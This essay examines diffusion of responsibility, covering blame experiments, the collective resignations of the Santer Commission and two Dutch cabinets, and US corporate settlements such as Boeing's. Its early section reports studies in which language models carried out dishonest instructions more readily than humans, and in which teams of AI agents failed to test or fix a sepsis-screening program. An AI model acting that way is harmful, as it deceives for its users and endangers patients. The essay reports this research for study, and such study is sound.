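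In a thesis on moral judgement, Keshmirian found that people punish someone less for causing harm as part of a group than for doing the same thing alone. But they don't necessarily punish every member of a group equally. In *Responsibility Attribution for Collective Decision Makers* (2015), Duch, Przepiorka and Stevenson had groups vote on how to divide money, with some members holding more votes than others, and let the recipients punish individual members. The recipients mainly punished the member who had proposed an unfair division and the one with the most votes.

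Outsiders will often look for the people who mattered most, even after a joint decision. But they can't identify them if the institution announces only that everyone agreed, without saying who made the proposal.

### Handing the work to AI

A person who is handed a decision at least has a reason to refuse it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied what happens when people delegate to machines instead, in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025). Participants instructed machines to carry out tasks in which cheating earned more money. They sought more cheating when they didn't have to spell it out and could instead choose examples for the machine to learn from or set it a general goal. This was true whether they chose to delegate or had to.

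The researchers also had people write instructions for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. People didn't always ask the models for more cheating than they asked of human helpers, but the models were far more likely than humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Adding specific prohibitions reduced this but usually didn't eliminate it. A human assistant may refuse a dishonest job, and a manager who gives the job to a machine loses much of that safeguard.

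Duties can also get lost among AI systems. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) with teams built from the same model. One task was to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000, but no program could do both. A single agent did the whole job, while in the team a manager split it among eight coders, who could not message each other directly.

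The study used five models from the AI company Anthropic. With the most capable, Mythos Preview, programs written by teams caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than programs written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the two least capable. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on patient data, to notice that it was missing cases, or to fix the problem when they did notice. Across all five models, the gap was 24 points, but it fell to 4 after the researchers allowed for these three behaviours.

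Srinivasan and colleagues tried to close the gap by telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, but this didn't work. Having the agents review each other's work didn't work either, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Appointing one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped more, but it closed the gap for only three of the five models. The most reliable measure was to appoint a safety lead and also have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. The written requirements alone hardly changed how often agents tested the program or noticed harm. They seem to have helped by making the coders more cautious in their own parts of the program.

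The results for other tasks were less clear. When the agents built a system to recommend news articles, the gap was only 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the other models, and diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of it for just one model. In another test, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for unethical clients. With an older model, Opus 4.1, a team with an independent ethics lead did better than a single agent. Another weakness is that the researchers used an AI model to look for signs of diffusion in the transcripts, and it had access to each run's outcome, though it had to quote evidence.

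These agents don't fear blame and have no careers to protect. They may have ignored problems outside their own part because their developer trained them to stick to the task they were given. The study is therefore better evidence about how to divide work than about why people shirk. But it fits the volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone may want someone to act but nobody knows who will. Companies that name a responsible person are trying to solve the same problem, but people can respond to being named in ways these agents can't, such as by hiding mistakes.

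### How far do the results carry over?

Most of the participants in these experiments were anonymous strangers who played for about €10 and made only one or two decisions. People at work know each other, can talk, and will meet again, which should make it easier for them to agree on who does what. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2018), in *Heterogeneous Groups Overcome the Diffusion of Responsibility Problem in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, argue that groups do better when their members differ, plausibly because it is then more obvious who should act. If one nurse is sitting next to the phone, the others will expect her to call, and she will know that they expect it. Borrowers who are liable for each other's loans may have a similar advantage if they are neighbours.

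In other ways, shared responsibility is a bigger problem in organisations than in a laboratory. Many more than eight people may take part in a decision, and perhaps none of them sees all of it. Acting can also mean giving up much more than a few euros. If, to call the engineer, each nurse had to give up half of what the vaccines were worth to her instead of a fifth, the chance of all five failing to call would rise from 13% to 42%.

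Some evidence suggests that people in companies also reason as the participants did. Andrew Fastow, the former chief financial officer of the energy company Enron, went to prison for his part in hiding its losses. Falk and colleagues quote him as saying that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO", though he added that this was no excuse. Thompson rejects the same argument in the case of the deputy head. One man's account after his conviction also can't show how much the argument influenced him at the time.

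We can't tell from experiments how large the effect is in a cabinet or a bank, but they suggest that it depends on the people as well as the structure. Campos-Mercade applies this to whistleblowing. If few employees would risk retaliation by reporting a wrong, several witnesses are more likely than one to produce a report. If nearly all of them would take the risk, a single witness is more reliable, because they can't leave it to someone else.

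## Does anything change after a collective resignation?

Ministers work together for years and have careers to lose, so shared blame may affect them differently from students in a laboratory. The European Commission resigned collectively in 1999, as did Dutch cabinets in 2002 and 2021. Reforms usually accompanied these resignations, but some were under way before anyone resigned. Several of the people who resigned were soon back in office.

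### The European Commission, 1999

In December 1998 the European Parliament failed to approve the Commission's accounts for 1996, after a long argument about fraud and mismanagement. The two institutions then agreed to have five outside experts find out who was responsible, and gave them less than two months.

According to the Committee of Independent Experts' *First report on allegations regarding fraud, mismanagement and nepotism* (1999), no commissioner had taken part in fraud or made money from it. But the Commission had launched expensive programmes without the staff to run them, and given much of the work to contractors it had little control over. Some commissioners told the experts they hadn't known what was going on in their departments. The experts considered this an admission of failure, because senior officials often knew about the problems.

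The experts also criticised individuals. Edith Cresson, a former French prime minister who was in charge of research and education, had failed for years to act on irregularities in a training programme called Leonardo. She hadn't told the Commission's president, Jacques Santer, about them when Parliament was deciding whether to approve the next stage. She had also shown favouritism in hiring a friend. Santer was responsible for the Commission's security office but had taken no real interest in it, and it had become a "state within a state".

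The experts' statement near the end that it was becoming "difficult to find anyone who has even the slightest sense of responsibility" got far more attention than these findings. The European University Institute's *The Fall of the Santer Commission (part 2)* describes how a leading member of Parliament and his staff spotted it within 15 minutes. Parliament's secretary general later claimed that the French expert, Pierre Lelong, had scribbled the words on scrap paper late at night to satisfy a Swedish colleague who wanted to mention the Commission's political responsibility. Many people suspected that Paris had told Lelong to keep the blame off Cresson, so the sentence may have been written to protect her by seeming to blame everyone.

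Cresson would not resign, and Santer had no power to dismiss her. European Voice (1999) reported that he telephoned the French prime minister, Lionel Jospin, and asked him to put pressure on her, but Jospin refused. Santer then refused to resign alone. The Socialists, the largest group in Parliament, would have accepted just Cresson's and Santer's resignations, but now warned that Parliament would remove the whole Commission if it didn't resign. Three commissioners, including Mario Monti of Italy, argued against a mass resignation, but all 20 resigned that night.

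Monti said afterwards that the real reason everyone had to go was that some commissioners "preferred not to take their own individual responsibilities", rather than a sense of shared responsibility. He had a reason to think so, having just lost his job over other people's failures, but European Voice's account of the evening supports him. Neil Kinnock, the British transport commissioner, told The Independent that the experts had not criticised his record but that he still felt obliged to resign.

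The resignation was not very costly for most of them. They stayed on as caretakers until September and were then entitled to half their pay for at least three years, as The Irish Times reported. They would have received this allowance even if Parliament had dismissed them.

Four of the 20 commissioners joined the next Commission under Romano Prodi, a former Italian prime minister: Monti, Kinnock, Erkki Liikanen of Finland and Franz Fischler of Austria. Prodi put Kinnock in charge of reforming the Commission's administration. Anderson (1999), in *Prodi Makes a Mark*, wrote that the corruption scandals had implicated none of the four, but that many members of Parliament still wanted an entirely new Commission. According to European Sources Online, one German Socialist had warned that anyone who had "used collegiality as a shield" would struggle to represent a new beginning. Reappointing the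 four was arguably fairer than the collective resignation, because it distinguished commissioners the experts had criticised heavily from those they had not.

Cresson did have to answer for her own conduct, but this took another seven years. The Court of Justice's *The Court declares that Mrs Edith Cresson acted in breach* (2006) describes how she wanted to appoint her friend, a dentist, as a personal adviser. Officials told her that at 66 he was too old to join her staff, so he was hired as a visiting scientist and worked for her anyway. The Court ruled that she had breached her duties but let her keep her pension because it considered the ruling penalty enough. In 2004, Belgian judges had dropped a criminal case over the appointment.

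The European University Institute's *The Fall of the Santer Commission (part 3)* describes substantial reforms after the resignation. In May 1999 the EU institutions agreed to set up an anti-fraud office, OLAF, and the Commission agreed to give Parliament more information about fraud cases. New spending rules took effect in 2002 and new staff rules in 2004. It isn't clear how much of this the resignation caused. The Commission had proposed an independent anti-fraud office in December 1998, before the experts started work, and their report would have put pressure on the Commission even if nobody had left.

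Some officials thought the reforms went too far. Patricia Bugnot, a senior official at the time, recalled that there was always somebody else checking, and feared that the extra layers of control would make people feel less responsible. Some of her colleagues said they would rather give up a project than face the new procedures. The school took the same risk when it made a second teacher check the allergy list. But Bugnot's account doesn't show whether the Commission caught fewer mistakes after the reforms, and the Commission had plainly been checking too little before them.

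### Can Parliament now dismiss a single commissioner?

Parliament can still dismiss only the whole Commission, but since 1999 it has gained more influence over individual members. Prodi made each new commissioner agree in writing that he could dismiss them. He also promised Parliament that if it lost confidence in a commissioner, he would seriously consider asking that person to resign. Jacques Delors, a former president of the Commission, opposed the promise, arguing that the Commission was a collective body whose members should not be held to account individually.

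The EU treaties now state that a commissioner must resign if the president asks. Cotter and Butler, in *The President of the European Commission*, describe this as an immense power because the wording appears absolute. Under a revised agreement between Parliament and the Commission (European Parliament, 2026), Parliament can ask the president to withdraw confidence in a commissioner. The president must then either require that person to resign or explain to Parliament why not. Nobody had to give such an explanation for keeping Cresson.

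Much depends on the president's willingness to use the power. An early test came in 2003, when investigators uncovered the secret accounts at Eurostat, many of which dated from before 1999. Some members of Parliament wanted Pedro Solbes, the commissioner responsible for Eurostat, to resign. Solbes replied that he could not take responsibility for something he hadn't known about. Prodi kept him, although the experts had rejected much the same excuse four years earlier.

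Del Monte (2024) notes in *The European Parliament's powers*, a briefing from Parliament's research service, that Parliament had never formally requested the removal of a sitting commissioner. But commissioners have left individually. John Dalli of Malta offered his resignation in 2012 after an OLAF investigation, then sued, claiming that the Commission president had forced him out. The court ruled that he had resigned voluntarily. Parliament has also used hearings to block individual candidates before a new Commission takes office, as it did in 2004 and 2019.

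Parliament can remove the Commission against its will only by passing a motion of censure, which needs two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members. In 2023 Parliament proposed changing the treaties so that it could censure individual commissioners, but the treaties have not been changed. Parliament has voted on four motions against Ursula von der Leyen's Commission since the 2024 elections, compared with nine between 1979 and 2024, according to Sieps' *The Centre Is Holding* (2026). The figures below come from the European Parliament's *MEPs reject motion of censure against the European Commission* and *MEPs reject motions of censure against the European Commission*, and from Bonini's *European Parliament saves von der Leyen for the fourth time* (2026).

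| Motion | For | Against | Abstained | Support among those voting for or against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 175 | 360 | 18 | 33% |
| October 2025, from the right-wing Patriots for Europe | 179 | 378 | 37 | 32% |
| October 2025, from The Left | 133 | 383 | 78 | 26% |
| January 2026 | 165 | 390 | 10 | 30% |

None of the motions came close to two-thirds. The January motion was more a protest against a trade agreement with South American countries than an attempt to hold someone to account for misconduct. A member of Parliament who objects to one commissioner's conduct has little use for such a motion, because passing it would remove the other commissioners too.

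The threat of collective dismissal can still change what the Commission does. In 1997, after an inquiry into the Commission's handling of mad cow disease, Parliament threatened to censure it if it didn't follow the recommendations within six months. Del Monte reports that the Commission largely complied. The Commission even proposed a treaty change to extend the EU's powers over health policy. Parliament had told the Commission exactly what to do and by when, whereas the 1999 resignation came with no such instructions.

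### The Dutch cabinet and Srebrenica, 2002

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, a Bosnian town that the United Nations had declared a safe area, and murdered about 8,000 Muslim men and boys. A lightly armed Dutch battalion had been there to protect it. In April 2002 the Netherlands Institute for War Documentation published an investigation that the Dutch government had commissioned. Its researchers blamed the Bosnian Serbs for the massacre, but also criticised Dutch politicians for sending soldiers on a badly planned mission without a clear mandate, and army leaders for keeping information from the defence minister.

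The cabinet of Wim Kok resigned six days later, a month before an election. No minister had forced the others out by refusing to resign, as Cresson had in Brussels. Instead, one minister, Jan Pronk, had made it known that he intended to resign, which made it harder for his colleagues to stay. Kok accepted a share of political responsibility but not guilt. He said that the international community was anonymous and could not take responsibility in front of the victims and survivors, but that he could.

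Two of the ministers most closely involved, Joris Voorhoeve and Hans van Mierlo, who had been ministers of defence and foreign affairs in 1995, had left the cabinet in 1998. Their successors resigned over decisions they had not made. Kok had been prime minister throughout, but he had already decided not to stand again and didn't return to politics. His ministers remained as caretakers until July. The army commander resigned the day after the cabinet.

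Kok's Labour Party lost nearly half its seats in May. The loss is hard to read as a verdict on Srebrenica, because the rise of the populist politician Pim Fortuyn and his murder nine days before the vote dominated the campaign.

Some of the most relevant reforms came before the cabinet resigned. A constitutional change in 2000 required the government to inform parliament before sending troops on missions abroad, and in 2001 the government revised the list of questions it had to answer about each mission, including whether it was feasible. After the cabinet fell, parliament held an inquiry and questioned ministers and officers under oath. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court held the state 10% liable for the deaths of about 350 men whom Dutch soldiers had let the Bosnian Serbs take from their base. Neither the ruling nor the rules on missions depended on the cabinet's resignation.

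### The Dutch cabinet and childcare benefits, 2021

For years the Dutch tax office treated parents as fraudsters, often over small errors, and demanded that they repay all their childcare benefit. Some owed tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary committee reported on this in December 2020, and the prime minister, Mark Rutte, called its findings uncompromising but fair. He accepted that there had been mistakes at every level of the political, administrative and legal system, but said that political responsibility lay with the sitting government alone.

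The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. Menno Snel, the junior finance minister in charge of the tax office, had already resigned over the affair in December 2019, so the collective resignation was a second attempt to answer for it. Rutte announced that the government would carry on as a caretaker, but that Eric Wiebes, Snel's predecessor, had decided to leave at once. Unlike Cresson, nobody in the cabinet publicly resisted resigning.

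An election was already due in March. Rutte's party won it with 34 of the 150 seats, one more than before. Coalition talks then took so long that the cabinet governed for almost a year after resigning. In January 2022 the same four parties formed another government, again under Rutte. Voters had the chance to remove him and didn't, which is a kind of accountability, but it also means the resignation did him little harm.

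A week before the cabinet resigned, prosecutors announced that they would not bring a case, because the tax office was immune as part of the state and they had found no grounds for prosecuting individual officials. The Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax office €2.75 million for unlawfully processing data on parents' nationality. One part of the state was therefore paying another with taxpayers' money, including the parents' own.

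In December 2020, before it resigned, the government promised each wronged parent €30,000. Tens of thousands have since received money, but many waited years for a full assessment of their losses. Rutte also promised to publish the documents behind the government's decisions and a list of decisions after every cabinet meeting, and the government began publishing both.

His most ambitious promise was a completely new system of benefits, starting with childcare. The next government planned to replace the childcare benefit in 2025 by paying most of the cost directly to providers. Ministers then postponed this to 2027, and later to 2029, so parents were still claiming the old benefit in 2026. In February 2024, three years after the whole cabinet resigned to acknowledge the scandal, a second parliamentary inquiry examined the government's wider policy on fraud and warned that a similar scandal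 could happen again.

### Why it is hard to tell what a resignation changed

Governments choose whether to resign, and what leads them to resign can also lead to reform. Comparing governments that resigned with those that stayed therefore doesn't isolate the effect of resigning, a difficulty economists call an identification problem.

Suppose 20 towns each have a scandal over contaminated water, ten of them serious and ten minor. After a serious scandal, inspectors arrive and cut contamination by 50%. After a minor one, it falls by 10%. These reductions are the same whether or not the council resigns. Eight of the ten councils with serious scandals resign, but only two of the ten with minor scandals do. Contamination then falls by an average of 42% in the towns whose councils resigned and by 18% in the others. Resigning seems to reduce contamination by an extra 24 percentage points, although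 in this example it has no effect.

The bias can also make resignations look less effective than they are. Governments may prefer to resign when they have little to lose, for example when an election is near or the prime minister is already leaving. Both Dutch cabinets resigned within about two months of an election. Such resignations might change less than those of governments with more to lose, so their poor results can't show that the practice never works. Case studies can at best establish the order of events. In the Dutch cases, the government promised parents the €30,000, and changed the rules on military missions, before the cabinets resigned, so the resignations can't have caused either decision.

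### Clear responsibility and individual resignations

Political scientists have studied a related question, whether politicians behave better when voters can tell whom to blame. Powell and Whitten's *A Cross-National Analysis of Economic Voting* (1993) found that voters reward or punish a government more strongly for the state of the economy when responsibility is clear. Margit Tavits's *Clarity of Responsibility and Corruption* (2007) found less corruption in countries with clearer responsibility, measured by features such as whether the government has a majority, how long cabinets last and how much influence the opposition has over policy. Tavits had expected this because politicians have more reason to fear losing office when voters can easily see who governs.

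Tavits measured how easily voters can identify the government responsible, not the minister, so this isn't necessarily an argument against blaming everyone together. A cabinet that stays or resigns as a whole can make that easier. Voters who are angry with a single-party government know which party to vote against, even if they don't know which minister made the mistake. In the Netherlands, four parties resigned together and the same four returned, so angry voters had a less obvious way to respond. In the EU, voters do not elect the Commission. The comparison between countries also can't prove that clear responsibility reduces corruption, since countries with different institutions differ in many other ways.

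The effect of a single minister's departure is easier to study because there are more cases. *The Corrective Effect of Ministerial Resignations on Government Popularity* (Dewan and Dowding, 2005) compares scandals in postwar Britain where a minister resigned after calls to do so with scandals where the minister stayed despite such calls. The scandals reduced the government's popularity, but a resignation made up for the loss. This comparison is better than one between governments with and without scandals, though prime ministers may remove ministers mainly when they expect it to restore popularity.

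A prime minister who knows that a resignation restores popularity has a reason to demand one, but a government could regain support without fixing the fault. There is better evidence that individual pressure has consequences for ministers. Berlinski, Dewan and Dowding (2010) found in *The Impact of Individual and Collective Ministerial Performance on the Tenure of Ministers* that British ministers facing a second call to resign were significantly more likely to lose their posts than those facing their first. A minister who has survived one scandal therefore has good reason to avoid another. A collective resignation gives no individual such a warning unless those who form the next government consider who did what, as Prodi at least partly did.

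### When no one's personal fault can be proved

Defenders of collective resignation can reply that changing behaviour is not its only purpose. Santer called the Commission's decision "a political act" and hoped that it would lead to deep reform, according to CORDIS's *President Santer defends Commissioners over resignation* (1999). Kok's resignation fits this defence much better than the Commission's. No Dutch minister had committed the massacre, the ministers most closely involved had left, and the survivors still had a claim to an answer from someone who spoke for the state. Kok accepted what Hannah Arendt called political responsibility, which doesn't require guilt.

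Resigning collectively is a weaker defence when investigators have already found personal faults. Resigning with 19 others let Cresson avoid resigning over her own conduct, but the experts had already set out what she did, and members of Parliament kept insisting that she must not return. Participants in experiments on group decisions similarly singled out whoever had proposed an unfair split.

Collective resignation also doesn't have to end the search for answers, though Thompson fears that such gestures do. In all three cases an investigation led to the resignation, so the public already had a detailed account of what went wrong. A resignation before any investigation would be more worrying, because there would be less pressure to investigate.

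A cabinet can combine political responsibility with personal responsibility. The whole Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021 but stayed at work for almost a year. Wiebes, who had once overseen the tax office, left his ministry on the day the cabinet resigned.

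## Do corporate settlements change how companies behave?

The effects of corporate criminal settlements are easier to measure than those of collective government resignations because settlements are much more common, and researchers have compared hundreds of them. After settling, companies seem to commit fewer offences of some kinds, especially while an outsider is monitoring them. But most chief executives of these companies keep their jobs and their pay, so a settlement may do little to deter future managers.

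### How the agreements work

In the United States, a company can be guilty of a crime that a single employee committed on the job, if the employee meant at least partly to benefit the company. Prosecutors can go to trial, accept a guilty plea, or make a deal that ends without a conviction. In a deferred prosecution agreement, they file a charge but hold the case open, usually for two or three years, and drop the charge if the company meets the terms. In a non-prosecution agreement, they normally file no charge, so no judge has to approve the deal. Judges can reject a deferred prosecution agreement, but Gallo, Lynch and Tomy (2023), in *Out of Site, Out of Mind*, note that they tend not to.

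A company that settles usually has to admit responsibility and agree to a statement of facts. If it later breaks the agreement, prosecutors can use the statement against it, which makes a conviction very likely. Gallo and colleagues collected 193 agreements that listed companies made with the Department of Justice between 2001 and 2019. The agreements lasted 30 months on average, and the median penalty was $17 million. Of these, 82% required the company to improve its compliance programme (its system for preventing and detecting offences), 51% required changes to its board, and about 31% required a monitor, an outsider whom the company pays but who reports to prosecutors.

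Prosecutors settle with companies partly because they fear harming people who did nothing wrong. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron, collapsed after prosecutors charged it in 2002, and about 28,000 employees lost their jobs. But this case may be unusual. Shirley (2023), in *Crime and Punishment*, cites a study of companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 that found no company had gone out of business because of its conviction.

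The agreements may not protect employees much, either. *The Effect of Deferred Prosecution Agreements on Firm Performance* (De Franco, Small and Wahid, 2019) compared 109 companies that made such agreements to 496 that the government prosecuted. After three years, employment growth was 11 percentage points lower and share returns were 21 points lower at the companies with agreements. These results are preliminary, and the agreements may not have caused the difference, because prosecutors don't choose at random which companies get them.

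### Why a fine can deter a company but not its manager

Suppose a drug company could earn an extra $100 million by hiding a side effect, but there is a 30% chance that prosecutors will find out and fine it $500 million. The fine would cost the company $150 million on average, so hiding the side effect would lose it an average of $50 million. A company that cared only about money would not do it.

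The manager who makes the decision owns 0.1% of the shares and would earn a $2 million bonus from the extra sales. Her share of the company's expected loss is $50,000, so she can expect to gain $1.95 million by hiding the side effect. The fine would have to exceed $7 billion to deter her through her shares alone. A fine that large might ruin the company, and other shareholders would bear 99.9% of the cost. Taking back her bonus if prosecutors discovered what she had done would not be enough, because a 30% chance of losing $2 million costs her $600,000 on average. Hiding the side effect would stop being profitable for her only if she risked losing about $6.5 million in pay, fines or future earnings. The same problem arises when a court orders a company, such as an AI developer, to pay damages.

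The legal scholars Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman replied to this objection in 1997. They argued that fining a company gives it a reason to watch its own staff, investigate them and report what it finds, all of which the state does badly. A company can see who signed what, and can dismiss a manager without proving a crime beyond reasonable doubt. Shirley describes the same theory, in which punishing the company gives it an incentive to set up better monitoring.

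A fixed fine can have the opposite effect, though, because a company that looks for crimes will find more of them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone at the drug company will hide a side effect. If the company does nothing, its expected fine is $30 million and its expected gain is $20 million, so it loses $10 million on average. A compliance team would cost $5 million and cut the chance of a crime to 5%, but it would also raise the chance that prosecutors learn of one to 90%. The company would then lose $22.5 million on average, so it would be better off without the team.

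Arlen and Kraakman therefore favoured lower penalties for companies that monitor their staff, report offences and cooperate. If the company's fine fell by 75% when it reported a crime, hiring the team would cost it about $5.6 million on average, less than doing nothing. If the fine fell by only 50%, hiring the team would cost about $11.3 million, and the company would still prefer not to look.

The theory also assumes that someone in the company is willing to act against its managers. The manager who earned the bonus will not want to pay for a compliance team, and may have a say in whether the company hires one. A board can overrule her, and the evidence on dismissals and pay gives some idea of how often boards do.

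### Do the people in charge pay?

When prosecutors settle with a company, they often charge no individuals. In *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat*, Brandon Garrett (2015) examined 306 deferred and non-prosecution agreements made between 2001 and 2014. Prosecutors charged individuals in connection with 104 of them, or 34%. They charged 414 people, of whom 26 were chief executives and most were middle managers. Of the 308 who were convicted, 128 went to prison.

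Another 63 people, about 15% of those charged, won acquittals or had their charges dismissed before trial. Garrett considers this failure rate far higher than usual in white-collar cases. One reason is that it can be hard to show what any one person intended in a complex organisation, an example of the problem of many hands. Garrett also worries that senior managers who control the negotiations may shift the blame onto junior staff. But he doesn't think prosecuting individuals could replace prosecuting companies, because often only the company can compensate victims or change its own policies.

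In 2015 the Department of Justice announced that companies would get no credit for cooperating unless they handed over all relevant facts about the individuals involved. *Corporate Crime and Punishment* (Lund and Sarin, 2021) reports that prosecutors charged individuals no more often afterwards, and perhaps less often.

Companies can discipline managers whom prosecutors leave alone. *Do Heads Roll* (Garrett, Li and Rajgopal, 2018) compared 109 listed companies that settled federal criminal cases with 2,801 that were never prosecuted. In the year of the settlement, 23.4% of the prosecuted companies changed their chief executive, about twice the usual rate. Most of the increase came from forced departures. Prosecutors charged only six of the chief executives, so boards removed some who had not been charged.

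The effect on chief executive turnover is smaller over a longer period. From two years before a settlement to two years after it, about 14% of chief executives left each year on average, compared with 11% in earlier years. Fewer than usual left in the two years after the settlement, which suggests that some companies had only brought forward a change they would have made anyway.

Garrett and colleagues found no evidence that chief executives took a pay cut. Bonuses rose in the year of the settlement, even at companies that kept the same chief executive, though the rise is not statistically significant in the comparison with companies that were never prosecuted. The researchers don't claim that settlements caused any of these changes. Some chief executives may have had nothing to do with the crime, and it would not be unjust for them to keep their pay. But if the manager in the example were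 a chief executive, a settlement might raise her risk of losing her job by about 11 percentage points, the average increase in this study. With a 30% chance of detection, that would add only about 3 points to her risk when she made her decision.

Shareholders have a reason to press for more discipline, since they pay the fine. Lund and Sarin doubt that they often do, because many shareholders are inattentive and share prices tend to rise when a company announces its fine, perhaps because investors are relieved that the case is over.

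### Do companies commit fewer offences afterwards?

Shirley compared companies that made agreements with prosecutors and companies that pleaded guilty, using 212 settlements from 2001 to 2018. After an agreement, companies were less likely to face another federal prosecution, and less likely to face action by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, over their accounts. Shirley found no similar fall in repeat prosecutions after guilty pleas. A plausible reason is that prosecutors usually require specific reforms in an agreement, while a company that pleads guilty is generally free to decide what to change.

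Yet companies that made agreements were more likely to break federal, state and local regulations afterwards. Shirley suggests that companies weigh costs and benefits, and may not consider the threat of prosecution serious enough to justify sweeping reform.

Gallo and colleagues compared how violations changed over time under 59 agreements that required a monitor and 134 that didn't. While the monitor was there, companies committed 18% to 25% fewer violations than those without one. Once the monitor left, violations returned to their earlier level.

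Companies with and without monitors had similar records before the agreements. The result also held when companies were matched on their characteristics and the wording of their agreements. Prosecutors' use of monitors has varied with the administration in office, which makes it less likely that monitors went to companies that were about to improve anyway. The Environmental Protection Agency inspected monitored companies as often as before, which suggests that it did not relax its oversight because a monitor was present, but this check covers only one regulator.

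Monitors can have a lot of power. The drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb entered a deferred prosecution agreement over securities fraud in 2005, and its monitor could require the company to take any step he thought necessary for compliance. He reported to prosecutors every quarter. After new misconduct came to light in 2006, he asked the company to replace its chief executive, and it did. Unlike a fine alone, this arrangement was accountability in Bovens's sense.

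Gallo and colleagues think monitors work by changing what managers treat as normal. They measured this by how executives talked about ethics and compliance when answering investors' questions. These answers improved while the monitor was there and then slipped back, except where the monitor stayed longer or had done similar work before. Talk is a weak measure of conduct, although it did change along with the number of violations. Monitors also cost about 2% of a company's net income, and companies that had one produced fewer patents even after the monitor left. Managers may therefore be eager to return to their old practices.

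Lund and Sarin counted listed companies that prosecutors had pursued more than once between 2001 and 2018 and found a steep rise. Some of the rise may come from the method, because a company counted as a repeat offender only from its second case, and few could have had two by 2003. Repeat offenders were also much larger than other offenders, which is more telling. Their fines were about twice as big on average, but tiny relative to the companies' assets or number of employees.

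| | Companies compared | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirley | Those with agreements and those that pleaded guilty | New federal prosecutions | Fewer after agreements |
| Shirley | The same | Violations of regulations | More after agreements |
| Gallo and colleagues | Those with a monitor and those without | Violations of many kinds | 18% to 25% fewer, but only while the monitor was there |
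| Lund and Sarin | All listed companies that prosecutors pursued | Companies with more than one prosecution | A steep rise |

These findings differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Federal prosecutions are rare, and only 22 companies in Shirley's sample had more than one settlement. Regulatory violations are much more common, averaging 46 per company in Gallo and colleagues' sample. A company can therefore avoid a second prosecution and still break more regulations. Prosecutors may also be slow to charge a company again, so a drop in prosecutions does not necessarily mean a drop in crime.

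A company may behave well under a monitor for two years and then relapse, so a study that covers several years after the agreement can miss the improvement. Shirley also had to estimate the dates of violations, and assumed that each happened two years before its case closed. If a company broke a rule in 2009, settled with prosecutors in 2010, and the case over that violation closed in 2013, the violation would be dated to 2011 and appear to follow the settlement. And because prosecutors don't publish their reasons for offering an agreement, the companies that get one may differ from others in ways that researchers can't see.

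The evidence on monitors is the most convincing, because the violations fell when the monitor arrived and rose when the monitor left. The evidence that agreements themselves reform companies is weaker, and none of these studies shows what would have happened if prosecutors had charged the managers as well.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. Boeing had changed MCAS, flight-control software that could push the plane's nose down, and the pilots did not know enough about the change.

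In January 2021 the Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deliberately misled the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, about the software. Prosecutors filed a deferred prosecution agreement the same day, in which Boeing admitted responsibility, according to the federal appeals court ruling *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (Fifth Circuit, 2026). Boeing agreed to pay a penalty of $243.6 million and more than $2 billion in compensation, and to improve its compliance programme, but the agreement didn't require a monitor.

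Prosecutors charged one of the two employees, Mark Forkner, who had been the chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX. His lawyers argued that engineers had not told him about the software change and that he was a scapegoat. A jury in Texas acquitted him of fraud in March 2022. Boeing had accepted responsibility for the deception, but no court had convicted anyone of it. The acquittal illustrates Garrett's point that a company's cooperation doesn't guarantee a conviction of the people involved. It doesn't prove that Boeing's admission was false, because prosecutors have to meet a high standard of proof.

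The victims' families learned of the agreement only after prosecutors had negotiated it. Judge Reed O'Connor ruled in 2023 that prosecutors had broken the law by not consulting the families, but that he had no authority to change the terms.

In January 2024, days before the agreement was due to end, a panel covering an unused exit blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. In May, the Department of Justice concluded that Boeing had breached the agreement. The department's official timeline, *United States v. The Boeing Company*, attributes the breach to Boeing's failure to design, implement and enforce a programme to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations. By the prosecutors' account, then, the main reform they had asked for was not in place after three years.

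Boeing next agreed to plead guilty and accept an independent monitor. O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December 2024 because it required the parties to consider diversity when choosing the monitor and gave the court too small a role in the choice. He later set a trial date. In May 2025, before the trial began, prosecutors signed a non-prosecution agreement worth $1.1 billion, under which Boeing would hire its own compliance consultant instead of having a monitor.

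O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025, but he disagreed with the prosecutors that this was in the public interest. He pointed out that Boeing had failed to reform under the first agreement, and that prosecutors now trusted it to do so with a consultant it would choose itself. He thought he had to grant the prosecutors' request because they had given reasons and had not acted in bad faith.

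Grenadier and Grenadier argue in *An Equilibrium Model of Deferred Prosecution Agreements* that a deferred agreement gives a company a valuable option to break it. Prosecution may look disastrous when the company signs, but less so a few years later. Boeing's case partly fits this, since the company broke its agreement and still avoided a conviction. But there is no sign that Boeing planned the breach, and it cost the company another large payment.

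Some of the families asked the Fifth Circuit to overturn both agreements and the dismissal, but it refused on 31 March 2026. The judges held that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately in a video call in May 2025, and that the court had no jurisdiction to review the decision to dismiss the case. They also ruled that the challenge to the 2021 agreement no longer had any purpose, because Boeing's breach had already released the government from it. Prosecutors can bring the charge again if Boeing breaks the 2025 agreement.

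Boeing's leaders have faced consequences mainly from the board and investors. The board removed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019, but Fortune (2022) cites him as a prime example of an executive leaving with a large pay package. He and Boeing must still defend a lawsuit from investors who say the company misled them about the plane, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Must Defend Against Institutional Investors’ 737 MAX Suit* (2026).

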